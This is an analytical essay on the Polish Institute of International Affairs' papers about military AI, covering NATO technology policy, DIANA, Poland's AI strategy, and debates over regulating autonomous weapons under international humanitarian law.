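# The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) on military AI, NATO and the lessons of the war in Ukraine

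## What PISM is and what it has written on military AI

The Polish Institute of International Affairs (Polski Instytut Spraw Międzynarodowych, or PISM) is a state research institute in Warsaw. Its analysts write short papers on foreign and security policy, mainly for Polish policymakers. A handful of these papers concern military AI, a loose term for anything from software that sorts intelligence to weapons that pick their own targets. In these papers, the analysts say they want NATO to keep a technological lead over Russia. They prefer a shared interpretation of existing law to a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In response to the war in Ukraine, they also call on the allies to build drone forces and AI systems that analyse what drones record.

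### A state institute

In *The Polish Institute of International Affairs* (2023), the legal scholar Jacek Wantoch-Rekowski traces the institute to an act of 1947. The original institute closed in 1993, and parliament revived it with the *Ustawa z dnia 20 grudnia 1996 r. o Polskim Instytucie Spraw Międzynarodowych* (1996), which still governs it. Under this act, PISM is a state body with its own legal personality. The prime minister appoints the director for five years, after a competition that the foreign minister runs. The foreign minister also appoints the institute's council and oversees PISM's compliance with the law and its statute.

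Poland's journal of laws, the Dziennik Ustaw, printed that statute in *Obwieszczenie Prezesa Rady Ministrów z dnia 21 kwietnia 2023 r.* (2023). Under it, PISM prepares analyses for the president, the speakers of both houses of parliament, the prime minister and several ministers, including the defence minister. It may also write on its own initiative. When the work serves the foreign minister's tasks, the director follows a plan the minister has approved.

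Nearly all of PISM's money comes from the state. In its financial statement for 2025, PISM (2026) recorded a budget subsidy of 21.1 million zlotys, or 96% of its revenue. Most of the rest came from training courses and grants. The subsidy's share had been 93% a year earlier, according to the state auditors in NIK's *Wystąpienie pokontrolne* (2025). In his development plan for PISM, *Koncepcja funkcjonowania i rozwoju Polskiego Instytutu Spraw Międzynarodowych* (2015), Sławomir Dębski, who directed the institute until June 2024, wanted at least a third of the budget to come from other sources and thought this possible within a short time. Wantoch-Rekowski concludes that PISM cannot function without the subsidy, and he doubts that it needs to exist as a separate body, since the foreign ministry could take over its tasks. He objects to duplicated work and spending on salaries, but does not accuse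 the analysts of bias.

The Polish government influences PISM through appointments, money and part of the work plan, but neither the act nor the statute lets a minister decide what a paper concludes. A profile of the institute, nonproliferation.eu's *The Polish Institute of International Affairs*, places it "between the world of politics and independent analysis" and says its mission includes promoting Polish foreign policy. PISM also does this in the United States, where its Washington office has registered under the law on agents of foreign principals. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Supplemental Statement* (2025) reports that the office lobbied Congress and executive branch departments in the six months to July 2025. A reader should expect PISM's authors to start from Poland's interests, and they do so openly.

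### The papers

PISM's best-known format is the Bulletin, which has appeared since 2001. The first issue, PISM's *Komunikat* (2001), was two pages long and went out in numbered copies to named recipients. The institute now publishes the series online, and PISM's *Bulletin, 2025* (2025) describes it as analytical papers by research staff, each on one topic. Dębski saw the Bulletin as a way to give everyone involved in foreign policy the same basic knowledge of current problems. He also wanted PISM's analysts to describe less and write more about what a development means for Poland and what its leaders could do about it.

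PISM publishes longer analyses as Strategic Files or Policy Papers, which run to several pages and usually have footnotes. European Sources Online's *PISM Strategic Files* lists issues from 2014 to 2023.

Four texts make up the core of PISM's writing on military AI.

- Maria Radziejowska (2014), in *Remote and Autonomous*, a Strategic File of October 2014, asked whether states should ban autonomous weapons in advance or first agree on how much human supervision the law requires.
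- Izabela Albrycht and Wojciech Lorenz, in PISM's *NATO Augments Its Technology Policy* (2022), published on 8 February 2022, asked what Poland and the other allies could gain from NATO's new policy on emerging technologies, and what they would have to do to gain it.
- Szymon Zaręba, in PISM's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Faces Challenges* (2023), published on 13 June 2023, asked what states could still do about autonomous weapons when negotiations had stalled.
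- Anna Maria Dyner (2025), in *Russia and Belarus Creating Drone Corps*, a Bulletin of 17 July 2025, asked what the two countries' new drone troops mean for NATO.

The subject moves from law to alliance policy, back to law, and then to forces and equipment, mostly because of events. When Radziejowska wrote, a campaign against "killer robots" had just brought the issue before the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members had held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014 and were to decide in November whether to continue. Poland was still outlining a national drone programme.

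Albrycht and Lorenz published in early 2022, sixteen days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NATO had by then adopted an AI strategy, and Russian troops were on Ukraine's borders. They treat AI as one of seven technologies on which NATO's ability to defend its members will depend, and mention ethics as a subject for the allies to keep discussing. Zaręba returned to the legal question after Russia had begun to block the CCW talks, where a single objection can stop a decision. Two years later, when the war had made drones a mass weapon, Dyner wrote about production, training and border protection. Her Bulletin mentions AI twice, both times as a means of analysing data from drones, and does not discuss autonomous weapons or the law of war.

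Five people wrote these texts over eleven years, and only Radziejowska and Zaręba take up the same question, so the texts do not form a single doctrine. All five writers, however, stay close to official Polish policy. Zaręba reports that Poland supports setting basic standards for autonomous weapons, and his own advice, that states should agree on how existing rules apply, is consistent with that position. Albrycht and Lorenz press the government to adopt a separate technology strategy and appoint an official responsible for the new technologies. But they are asking it to move faster in a direction it had already chosen, since Poland's 2020 National Security Strategy also called for developing such technologies.

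The formats also limit what the papers can prove. PISM's authors interpret policy and recommend action, but they do not test drones or measure how often targeting software misidentifies targets. Radziejowska supports her legal argument with more than two dozen footnotes to treaties, official documents and academic articles, so a reader can check it. Dyner gives figures for Russia's use and production of drones without naming a source for them, and the only links in her Bulletin lead to other PISM publications. Her figures may well be right, but a reader needs other evidence for what a weapon can do. The papers are more useful as a record of how specialists in Warsaw understood a problem and what they wanted done.

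### Three things called "military AI"

Much of the confusion about military AI comes from the term itself. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Nathan Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) review the kinds of system that armies call AI and argue that an objection to one kind often does not apply to another. They would rather name the system than use the term. Three of their categories matter for PISM's papers, and the example of a drone carrying explosives that attacks an enemy vehicle on a road behind the front shows how they differ.

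Suppose first that the army has a *decision-support system*. Reconnaissance drones and satellites send back far more images than analysts can look at. Software searches the images, marks a shape as a probable military vehicle and puts it on a list of proposed targets. An officer examines the proposal and orders the strike, and a pilot flies the attack drone by remote control, so the AI does not control the weapon.

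*Terminal guidance* is used at the end of the attack, after the pilot has found the vehicle on the drone's camera and marked it on the screen. The defenders' jamming may then cut the radio link, and without help the drone would probably miss. Software on board therefore keeps the marked vehicle in the centre of the picture and steers towards it. Wood and colleagues call this "last mile targeting" and discuss it for systems that have only limited autonomy or have lost contact with their operators.

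With an *autonomous weapon*, nobody has seen the vehicle before the launch. The crew gives the drone an area to search and a type of target. The drone flies there, its software compares what the camera records with that type, and it attacks when it detects a match, without a person choosing that particular vehicle.

| Use of AI | Who or what finds the vehicle | Who or what chooses it | Who can stop the attack |
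| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-support system | Software, in reconnaissance data | An officer, from the software's proposals | The officer before launch; the pilot while the link holds |
| Terminal guidance on a piloted drone | The pilot, through the drone's camera | The pilot | The pilot while the link holds; after that, nobody |
| Autonomous weapon | Software on the drone | Software, within limits that people set | A supervisor, if the drone has a working link and accepts an order to abort; otherwise nobody |

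Radziejowska explains a similar scale from a 2012 US Defense Department directive. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, "on the loop" if the weapon selects targets but an operator can intervene, and "out of the loop" if it needs no further intervention. Terminal guidance counts as "in the loop" because the pilot selected the vehicle. Zaręba reports that states agree, in principle, not to count a weapon as autonomous merely because it has some automated functions, such as targeting or an autopilot.

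The categories in the table are less distinct than they look. An officer with a long list and little time may approve whatever the software proposes, so that in practice the software selects the vehicle. Wood and colleagues list this tendency, automation bias, among the common objections to decision support. Terminal guidance is also hard to classify. If the drone loses sight of the marked vehicle behind some trees and its software can lock on to a similar one, the machine selects the target instead of the pilot, and the drone is an autonomous weapon for the last few seconds of its flight.

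Whether a weapon is autonomous can also depend on how its owners set it. Radziejowska describes sentry robots on South Korea's border that detect people from two miles away by day and carry a machine gun and a grenade launcher. They can fire under human control, but she notes that Human Rights Watch had reported an automatic mode as well.

PISM's analysts write about different kinds of military AI. Radziejowska and Zaręba write about autonomous weapons. When Dyner recommends AI, she means a system in which drones supply data for analysis, both to watch an adversary and to find gaps in the allies' own defences. This is close to decision support, so her argument doesn't support machines that choose targets, and the case for banning autonomous weapons doesn't count against her proposal. Albrycht and Lorenz are harder to place because they recommend AI, big-data analysis and autonomous systems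 together and don't specify how much a person should decide.

### Poland's position

Poland borders Ukraine, Belarus and Kaliningrad, a Russian region on the Baltic that is separate from the rest of Russia. It is on NATO's Eastern Flank, the group of members nearest to Russia and Belarus. Albrycht and Lorenz write that Poland, as a medium-sized country, cannot balance Russia's military potential by itself.

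Poland depends on allied help arriving. NATO plans to defend a threatened member by sending troops there, and Russia has built weapons to keep them out, which military planners call anti-access and area-denial systems. Albrycht and Lorenz add that Russia could destroy critical infrastructure in allied countries or disrupt satellite navigation. Any of this could delay or stop the reinforcements. On this reasoning, a lead in AI affects whether allied soldiers can reach Poland, while for a country far from the front it might be a question of prestige or industry.

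The same exposure appears in other forms in the later papers. Zaręba wants legal uncertainties cleared up because he considers Poland potentially more vulnerable than other states to the use of autonomous weapons. Dyner writes that Belarusian drones already fly near the Polish border, apparently to follow patrols and observe defences, which helps the Belarusian side direct migrants who are trying to cross. Geography plays a smaller part in Radziejowska's paper. She presents Russia as one of several developers of autonomous technology in her account of the CCW talks, and her discussion of Poland is mostly about rules for drone flights and the army's modernisation plan.

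An exposed country would gain from limits on the weapons its neighbour might use against it, but it would lose if those limits bound only its allies. PISM's authors resolve this by asking for clearer rules that leave the allies free to develop the technology. Poland's location makes that answer understandable, but it is not the only one available. In 2023 Zaręba counted Sweden, which also lies on the Baltic and was then about to join NATO, among the countries that favoured as broad a ban as possible.

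## The case for a NATO lead in military technology

Izabela Albrycht and Wojciech Lorenz make the broadest case for military AI in any PISM paper. Writing on 8 February 2022, they start from the premise that Poland cannot match Russia alone and needs allied troops, who would have to get past Russia's anti-access systems. They argue that NATO can manage this only with better technology than Russia has. The allies with the weakest technology and the greatest need of help, including Poland, therefore gain most if NATO develops that technology jointly.

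### Does Poland's defence depend on a technological lead?

Poland's weakness relative to Russia is hard to dispute. Poland spent 4.3% of its GDP on defence in 2025, according to Defence24's *Poland will fight for NATO AI*, but Russia has nearly four times as many people and a nuclear arsenal. The claim that Poland relies on reinforcements is also sound. In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (8 July 2026), allied leaders said they were investing in their ability to deploy and sustain their forces. They also listed long-range strike, air and missile defence, and uncrewed systems, which are roughly what an army needs to get through defences like Russia's.

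Albrycht and Lorenz make a similar argument about China. They expect that a war over Taiwan could tie up the American forces that Europe relies on, though they don't regard China as a direct military threat to NATO.

Albrycht and Lorenz's boldest claim is that a technological advantage will decide whether the allies can send help at all. They recommend AI, data analysis and autonomous systems as ways to weaken Russia's defences, but they don't work through an example. NATO might, for example, need to ship a brigade to a Polish port while Russia threatens the port with missiles from Kaliningrad. AI could combine satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted radio signals to find the launchers before the ships sail, and drones that can navigate without a radio link could then attack the launchers. But the brigade would also need ships, railway wagons, a stock of air-defence missiles and a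 government willing to send it, and better software can't supply these.

Even where technology matters, owning the best of it is not enough. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council in Washington, argues that NATO's edge will come from building AI into the networks its members share. She adds that winning requires control of the electromagnetic spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry data links, radar and satellite navigation. An enemy can corrupt a system's training data, deceive its sensors or cut the relays that connect it. Her evidence is expert opinion from interviews and a closed workshop, so it can't settle how a real campaign would go. Her argument does fit Poland's situation, since Russia would try to jam any force that came to help. Defence24's *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of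 multi-domain operations* applies the same point to the Eastern Flank, warning that a sophisticated algorithm on an unreliable network can become one more dependency. It advises keeping procedures that work without computers.

Kunertova also questions the goal itself. In one of her scenarios, leaders overestimate what AI will soon do for them, and countries race for advantages that do not exist, which makes everyone less safe. Albrycht and Lorenz do not consider this possibility and treat falling behind as the danger.

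A NATO lead is also largely an American one. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from a defence think tank in Tallinn, describes the United States as dominant in both the military use of AI and the AI industry, while European members adopt the technology unevenly. Albrycht and Lorenz hoped a common policy would narrow such gaps. They noted that the EU spent 2.3% of GDP on research and development in 2020, compared with 3% in the United States. They expected NATO's programme to raise European spending, reduce Europe's dependence on American support and make the Alliance more useful to Washington. ICDS now argues that the European allies must be able to use AI in defence without the United States. If American companies and forces hold most of the lead, it protects Poland only as long as the United States shares the technology.

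The claim that the less advanced allies would gain most is sound on security but less certain on economics. Better allied air defences help Poland whoever builds them, and help it more than they help Portugal, which is much further from Russia. Albrycht and Lorenz also promise Polish firms a stronger place in world markets, but they acknowledge that the less advanced countries start behind. The United States, France, Britain, Germany and Italy could bring existing start-up programmes and test centres, while other members would have to build theirs almost from scratch.

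Albrycht and Lorenz want NATO to give every member an equal opportunity to take part and to innovate faster than its adversaries. These aims can conflict. If NATO picks the most promising companies wherever they are, much of the money will probably go to countries that already have many of them, but spreading the money evenly may slow NATO down. They call speed the "crucial objective", but they don't say how much fairness NATO should give up for it.

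### The rules NATO set for military AI

The common policy had already produced an AI strategy, which NATO adopted in October 2021. Its members agreed to set an example of responsible use, adopt AI faster, protect their own systems and guard against hostile ones. They also agreed on six Principles of Responsible Use, which cover every kind of military AI:

- **Lawfulness.** In developing and using AI, allies obey their own laws and international law. Where relevant, that includes human rights and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.
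- **Responsibility and accountability.** People exercise appropriate judgment and care, and it is clear which humans are responsible.
- **Explainability and traceability.** People can understand a system well enough for its purpose and can review its sources and procedures.
- **Reliability.** Each system has well-defined uses, and allies test its safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life.
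- **Governability.** Operators can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.
- **Bias mitigation.** Developers take active steps to minimise unintended bias in systems and data.

If engineers have tested software for spotting military vehicles only on summer drone footage, the reliability principle would require new tests before an army relied on it in snow. Other principles are much looser. "Appropriate" judgment can mean that an officer studies each image or approves a long list, and NATO left its members to decide which. The principles do not ban or approve any particular weapon, including autonomous weapons.

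Albrycht and Lorenz wanted the allies to keep discussing ethics. They expected common standards to give all members a similar culture of innovation, which would make it easier for them to work together.

NATO revised the strategy in July 2024. It kept the principles and the general aims, and made four main changes:

- **Generative AI.** The earlier text had not discussed systems that produce text, computer code, images and sound. NATO now called it vital to use them as soon as possible, where they apply, and warned that adversaries could use AI for disinformation that sways elections or demoralises troops.
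- **Testing and validation.** NATO planned an Alliance-wide system of checks, using test centres across its territory, to establish whether an AI application works safely and meets the principles.
- **Data.** NATO made reliable data, free of unintended bias, a precondition for reliable AI.
- **Interoperability.** The members had already wanted their forces to work together. They now aimed for growing interoperability between all AI systems in the Alliance.

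Some of this matches what the 2022 paper asked for. Albrycht and Lorenz expected technology policy to help members meet their targets under the NATO Defence Planning Process, which sets out the forces and equipment each member should provide. In 2024 NATO undertook to use the same process to bring AI into allied forces in measurable steps. The revised strategy matches the paper poorly on other points. Albrycht and Lorenz wanted the closest possible coordination with the European Union, but the strategy mentions only the UN, not the EU. It also offers no money to members that lack the laboratories or staff to keep up.

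NATO has since gone further. In February 2025 it approved a data strategy under which members are to share data and AI models more widely by 2030 while keeping control of their own data. The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 (NATO, 2026) advises members to follow common digital principles and makes them compulsory for any country that joins the shared networks for NATO-led operations. Any force that came to Poland's aid under NATO command would probably depend on such networks, so this requirement may serve Albrycht and Lorenz's purpose better than another general statement about AI.

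NATO's commitment to the six principles has become less prominent. In 2021 the allies promised that their AI would be "in accordance with" them. Under the 2026 strategy, NATO is to speed up the use of AI in its digital services "with consideration for" them. At Ankara the leaders announced a shared "warfighting cloud" and the adoption of "powerful AI models", and did not mention the principles. The allies have not repealed the principles, and a short summit text leaves out many things. But ICDS reports that the second Trump administration has cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy to compete with China. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with the common principles. Albrycht and Lorenz expected NATO's technology policy to produce both a technological lead and shared standards, but the United States,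 which contributes most to the lead, is now less interested in the standards.

### DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund

NATO created two bodies to turn policy into products, both of which were still plans when Albrycht and Lorenz wrote. One is the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a programme that helps young companies turn an idea into something they can sell. According to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)*, DIANA publishes a military problem and invites companies to propose solutions, usually with technology that also has civilian uses. The winners receive grants without giving up any ownership. They can develop and test their products at DIANA's sites, and DIANA introduces them to investors and possible military customers.

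DIANA launched its first three competitions in June 2023. By June 2025 it had more than 20 accelerator sites and over 180 test centres, and could work with hundreds of innovators a year. Albrycht and Lorenz had expected a pool of around 20 start-ups. Defence24 reports that in 2026 DIANA asked companies for AI tools to help NATO's operational command with simulation, wargames and targeting.

The other body, the NATO Innovation Fund, invests in start-ups instead of giving them grants. It has €1 billion to spend over 15 years. In October 2021, 17 allies signed a letter of intent to join, and by June 2025 the fund had 24 members, including Poland. The United States, France and Canada were not among them.

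NATO's fund of €1 billion over 15 years provides about €67 million a year for the whole Alliance. Albrycht and Lorenz put the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development in the EU, at €8 billion for the seven years to 2027, or about 17 times as much per year. The two funds do different jobs, but the gap helps explain why Albrycht and Lorenz worried about rivalry between EU and NATO programmes. They feared that some states would withhold innovations from NATO, or insist that anything developed with EU money serve only EU missions. Start-ups working on the same military uses of AI might also join separate EU and NATO programmes, which would waste money.

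They also admitted that private companies might avoid defence because it was too uncertain or because they did not want to work with the military, and proposed financial incentives to attract them. Private investors have since put considerably more capital into defence, though it is still a marginal share of the private market, according to the Innovation Scale-Up Package that the allies agreed in July (NATO, 2026). The allies called on investors to raise that share significantly over the next three years.

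The package also deals with obstacles on the governments' side. A start-up can survive a risky project if it can expect a contract at the end, but armies buy slowly. In 2025 the allies had promised to find, test and adopt new products, generally within 24 months. Many small firms cannot produce in quantity even when they have a buyer, so NATO has started the "NATO Engine", a listing service that connects them with factories that have spare capacity. NATO takes no part in the contracts. Albrycht and Lorenz mentioned faster purchasing only in passing and said little about factories, but slow purchasing and limited production capacity now look at least as important as the reluctance of private firms.

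### What Poland did afterwards

Albrycht and Lorenz recommended that Poland adopt a technology strategy, appoint a government or defence ministry representative for new technologies, set up a civil-military accelerator, and specialise in fields that would help defend the Eastern Flank, including AI and autonomous systems. Poland has since taken steps that resemble most of these. There is no evidence that the paper led to any of them, and NATO was encouraging all its members to move in the same direction.

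In August 2024, Poland's Ministry of National Defence issued *Resortowa strategia sztucznej inteligencji do roku 2039* (2024), its strategy for adopting AI by 2039. The strategy began by acknowledging gaps in the ministry's readiness. Polish officials had helped draft NATO's documents on data and AI, but the ministry had written none of its own. It had no overall plan for AI, had not decided how ambitious to be, and had made nobody clearly responsible for AI as a whole, although Albrycht and Lorenz had asked for a strategy and a responsible official two and a half years earlier.

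Its reasoning is close to theirs. The ministry wants AI to give Poland a technological advantage over potential adversaries and so strengthen deterrence and defence. The document is narrower than the one they proposed. It covers one technology and one ministry, while they wanted a working group from several ministries, business and research to plan for new technologies in general. It also leaves the timetable and milestones to a later document. The ministry gives cooperation with the United States the highest priority in its foreign relations, but it also promises to follow NATO's AI strategy. If ICDS is right about American policy, these two commitments may become harder to combine.

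The ministry decided to divide the work instead of appointing one representative. New units in the ministry and the General Staff would set policy, and an AI Implementation Centre would handle research, test methods and the assessment of commercial products. Defence24's *From strategy to practical use. How Polish Armed Forces introduce AI* reported that the centre will answer to the commander of the Cyberspace Defence Forces and that it was still being set up about a year after the first announcement in July 2024. The centre could give the army the expertise it lacked. But a military unit cannot direct the ministries in charge of industry or science, which was part of the coordination that Albrycht and Lorenz had in mind. One of the cyber force's deputy commanders said that the armed forces already used AI, including language models, inside closed military systems.

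The accelerator opened in Kraków on 22 January 2026 as part of DIANA. According to Polskie Radio's *NATO defence innovation accelerator opens in Kraków* (2026), a consortium under the AGH University of Science and Technology and the Kraków Technology Park runs it, and it will support counter-drone systems, AI and the protection of critical infrastructure. Poland also has ten DIANA test centres and an office of the Innovation Fund, a combination that no other country on the Eastern Flank has. This is some evidence that a country can start with little and still win a place in the common system. It is not yet evidence of results, and at the opening the defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, called turning discoveries into useful products Poland's greatest challenge.

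The ministry's strategy shows less sign of specialisation. It covers uses of AI from autonomous weapons to medical diagnosis and online courses. It suggests some priorities, including decision support, intelligence, logistics and military mobility (the movement of troops and equipment). Mobility is closest to Albrycht and Lorenz's concern with getting reinforcements to Poland. But the ministry did not choose a field in which Poland would develop technology for the rest of NATO.

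Polish experts tried to claim such a role in 2026. The SET Foundation, later joined by the Defence Institute, proposed that Poland host a NATO Centre of Excellence for AI. NATO had 30 such centres, which work on doctrine, standards and training in particular fields, but none dealt only with AI. The experts pointed to Poland's closeness to the war in Ukraine, its cyber security skills and its defence spending, and wanted the government to present the plan at the Ankara summit. Defence24 warned that France had been working on a rival bid since 2025 and suggested a joint centre.

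France won the contest, and by October it had the backing of London, Berlin and Rome for a centre in Rennes, despite early American resistance, according to La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026). The centre is due to open in the summer of 2027 and will work on the development, evaluation and interoperability of military AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026). On 24 November The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026) reported that Poland had joined as one of four partners. In mid-November France was still seeking NATO's approval, and EconoTimes' *France Seeks NATO Recognition for Planned Rennes Defense AI Center* (2026) noted that the Alliance was reviewing how it approves new centres.

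If the centre helps allied systems work together, its location matters little for Poland's security, but it matters more for Polish industry and influence, because a host attracts specialists and has a stronger say in the work. Mariusz Nogaj, a retired colonel who once directed NATO's counter-intelligence centre in Kraków, supported the Polish bid but warned that, unless Poland defined its interests clearly, it would get "another prestigious institution that we pay for, while others draw the benefits". His warning applies at least as much to Poland as a partner in Rennes as it would have if Poland were the host.

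## The case for applying existing law to autonomous weapons

NATO's six principles do not specify which autonomous weapons a state may lawfully build and use. Maria Radziejowska addressed that question in 2014 and Szymon Zaręba in 2023, and both advised states to start from existing law.

### Definitions and weapons reviews first

Radziejowska thought states should agree on what an autonomous weapon is before deciding whether to ban it. She noted that people often confused such weapons with automated ones, which only follow pre-programmed instructions. Only the United States and Britain had published a policy. Britain promised that its weapons would always be under human control, while the United States required "appropriate levels of human judgment". Radziejowska found these positions closer than they looked, because both left states to work out how much human involvement was necessary.

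Her other proposal concerned weapons reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful when they study, develop or acquire it. The weapon must not be indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering. Soldiers must also be able to use it within the rules on targeting, which require them to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect, and take feasible precautions. Radziejowska judged that the machines of 2014 were better than people at collecting and sorting data but could not weigh civilian lives against a military gain.

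States did not conduct these reviews consistently and had not agreed on how open to be about them. Radziejowska wanted common standards and transparency about research projects, and thought these were a realistic alternative to a total ban for the time being.

A state still reviews its own weapons, and no outside body can overturn its judgment. Software can also change after the review. In September 2026 France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems as an open question, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. States had still not closed the gap that Radziejowska identified twelve years earlier.

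She did not rule out a ban, and asked whether states could prohibit autonomous weapons in advance, as they had prohibited blinding laser weapons in 1995. She also accepted that some objections to machines that kill are ethical and would remain even if the machines obeyed every rule. She linked these objections to the Martens clause, an 1899 provision that keeps people under the protection of "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies.

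### Zaręba's common interpretation

By 2023 Zaręba thought the chances of a ban were slim. China, Israel, Russia and the United States had advanced programmes, were partly fielding the weapons and rejected a ban. He expected these four to ignore any ban that other states adopted. Even milder rules would be hard to agree on, because Russia had been blocking the CCW's work since 2022.

Humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon, and states are responsible for what their forces do. But states have not agreed how rules written for human soldiers apply when software picks the target. Zaręba therefore wanted as many states as possible to confirm that the rules apply and to interpret them in the same way. Because the Geneva talks were blocked, he proposed starting in Europe and NATO, and he thought regional standards could later become the basis for universal ones.

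He counts NATO's principles as a step in this direction. He describes them as principles for autonomous weapons, but they cover all military AI.

Two disputes stood in the way of any agreement, and behind them lay the question of whether to have new rules at all. Zaręba placed the states as follows in 2023:

| Question | Position | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must a weapon learn to count as autonomous? | Yes, it must be able to adapt and learn | France, China |
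| | No | United States and others |
| How much human control? | No weapons completely beyond human control | France, Germany |
| | People must be able to withdraw the weapon | China |
| | Exceptions in at least some cases | United States |
| | The concept is politicised and of little use | Russia |
| What kind of rules? | As broad a ban as possible | Most of Latin America; many states in Africa, Asia and the Middle East; Austria, Belgium, Sweden |
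| | Basic standards, binding or not | Poland, France, Germany, United States |
| | No further regulation | Australia, Britain, Israel, Russia |

The dispute over learning affects which weapons a treaty would cover. A drone whose image-recognition software was trained in a laboratory and then frozen could search a road and attack a tank by itself, but it would learn nothing in flight. If only weapons that learn count as autonomous, a state could sign a strict treaty and keep this drone.

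The dispute over human control is similar. The Franco-German test rules out only weapons completely beyond human control, so almost any weapon that a person launches within set limits could pass. China's test looks stricter, but a drone that has lost its radio link would fail it, and heavy jamming in war often cuts those links.

### The rival positions

Supporters of a broad ban hold that a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies, even if that person is an enemy soldier. They also argue that political leaders and commanders will feel less responsible for deaths they did not directly order, and so will be under less pressure to end a war. A clear prohibition also has an advantage over a shared interpretation of existing law, because soldiers and engineers can understand it without a lawyer.

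The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a narrower version in a working paper for the August 2026 talks (ICRC 2026). It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

The Polish philosopher Maciej Zając doubts that a broad ban can attract the states that matter. In *Beyond Deadlock*, Zając (2022) found that the roughly forty countries that had endorsed one, leaving China aside, either expected no regular war in the next two decades or expected to fight a technologically superior enemy. Poland is in neither group, because it fears a war and hopes to have better technology than Russia if one comes.

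Governments that want no new rules on autonomous weapons have a better case than their critics usually allow. Existing law already bars armies from using any weapon they cannot direct at a military target, however it works. A detailed treaty might also be out of date within a few years. Machines do not rape or take revenge. Radziejowska went further, writing that if an autonomous system proved more precise than soldiers, commanders could arguably have a legal duty to choose it.

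That depends on proof of precision, which an outsider can seldom check. It also leaves each government to decide what the law requires of its own weapons. Russia illustrated this problem in September 2026, when it told the other CCW states that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. It also called human control important, which it had not done in Zaręba's 2023 account, but it wanted each state to choose its own form of control. Russia commits itself to very little by accepting Zaręba's premise that existing law applies, because it rejects the common interpretation.

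Poland supports basic standards as a compromise. In 2023 it joined the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. Zaręba lists Britain and Australia among the states that saw no need for further regulation. There is evidently little difference between restating the law and adding to it, which helps such proposals attract military powers.

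Zając proposes a stricter compromise. He would ban autonomous weapons from carrying nuclear arms, and suspend using them against people, miniaturising them and letting them learn in combat, the last because a weapon that rewrites its own software may behave in ways nobody has tested. He prefers renewable moratoria to permanent bans because no one can know whether software will eventually be able to make the harder legal judgments. He also proposes regional bans, modelled on Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone, but admits that they give little protection against an attacker from outside the region. They would do little for Poland unless Russia joined. The moratoria are more useful, and they would add some of the content that Zaręba's common interpretation lacks.

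### When the weapon attacks the wrong vehicle

Suppose a crew sends an autonomous drone to search a stretch of road behind the front and attack military lorries. The drone finds a civilian lorry carrying grain under a green tarpaulin, classifies it as military and kills the driver.

If the commander knew that farmers were using the road, or that the software had misidentified such lorries in tests, existing law works reasonably well. He had to do what was feasible to verify the target, and he could have narrowed the search area or chosen another weapon. His state is responsible for the violation. Whether he has committed a war crime depends on what he knew and intended, and carelessness alone may lead only to military discipline.

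The case is harder when nobody made an obvious mistake. In this version, the drone passed its legal review, the crew followed the instructions, and reconnaissance showed no civilian traffic. Zaręba reports the argument that commanders remain responsible because they ordered the weapon's use, defined its task or failed to stop it. But criminal law generally punishes commanders for what they intended, knew or should have known, and this error is none of those. The doctrine of command responsibility does not help much either, because it covers crimes by subordinates, and a drone cannot commit a crime. Zaręba adds that it must be technically possible to stop the weapon at any time. But jamming, which is one of the main reasons for giving a drone autonomy, can make that impossible.

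A human gunner can make the same honest mistake, and usually nobody goes to prison for it. But every drone running the same software version may repeat the error, which is foreseeable after the first lorry is hit. A commander who then keeps using the drones without finding out what went wrong is in a much weaker legal position, provided that investigators can reconstruct what the software detected.

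The manufacturer might also be responsible, for instance if it hid failed tests. Zaręba notes that the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe took this view in January 2023, and Radziejowska had suggested looking at product liability. Both treat the details as unsettled.

Zaręba reports that the ban's opponents also suggest that when a weapon escapes control, the state that owns it could pay for the damage regardless of fault. The Liability Convention of 1972 already applies this rule to states that launch satellites, if the satellites cause damage on the ground. After the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars.

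A similar rule for weapons could bring the lorry driver's family compensation without a long search for the culprit, and it would give states a financial reason to test their software. It would not punish anyone. Zaręba's wording might not even cover this case, because the drone never escaped control; it misread a lorry while carrying out the mission its crew had given it. States would also have to decide whether to pay for accidents in attacks that were otherwise lawful. Most importantly, the convention applies only to space objects, so existing law is not enough on this point, and the opponents of a ban have to propose a new rule borrowed from a treaty on another subject.

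The narrower bans would not have saved the driver either, because the drone was searching for vehicles rather than people, and a military lorry is a military objective by nature. Limits on where and for how long such drones may search, especially near civilians, would have helped more.

### Can a treaty work without the major powers?

Zaręba supports his scepticism by pointing to the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which he says the leading military powers do not comply with. China, Russia and the United States never joined either treaty, so they had no duty to comply. The mine treaty still changed a good deal. More than 160 states joined, most members that had stockpiles destroyed them, and the legal trade in these mines nearly stopped. The United States, though outside the treaty, restricted its own use of the mines for long periods.

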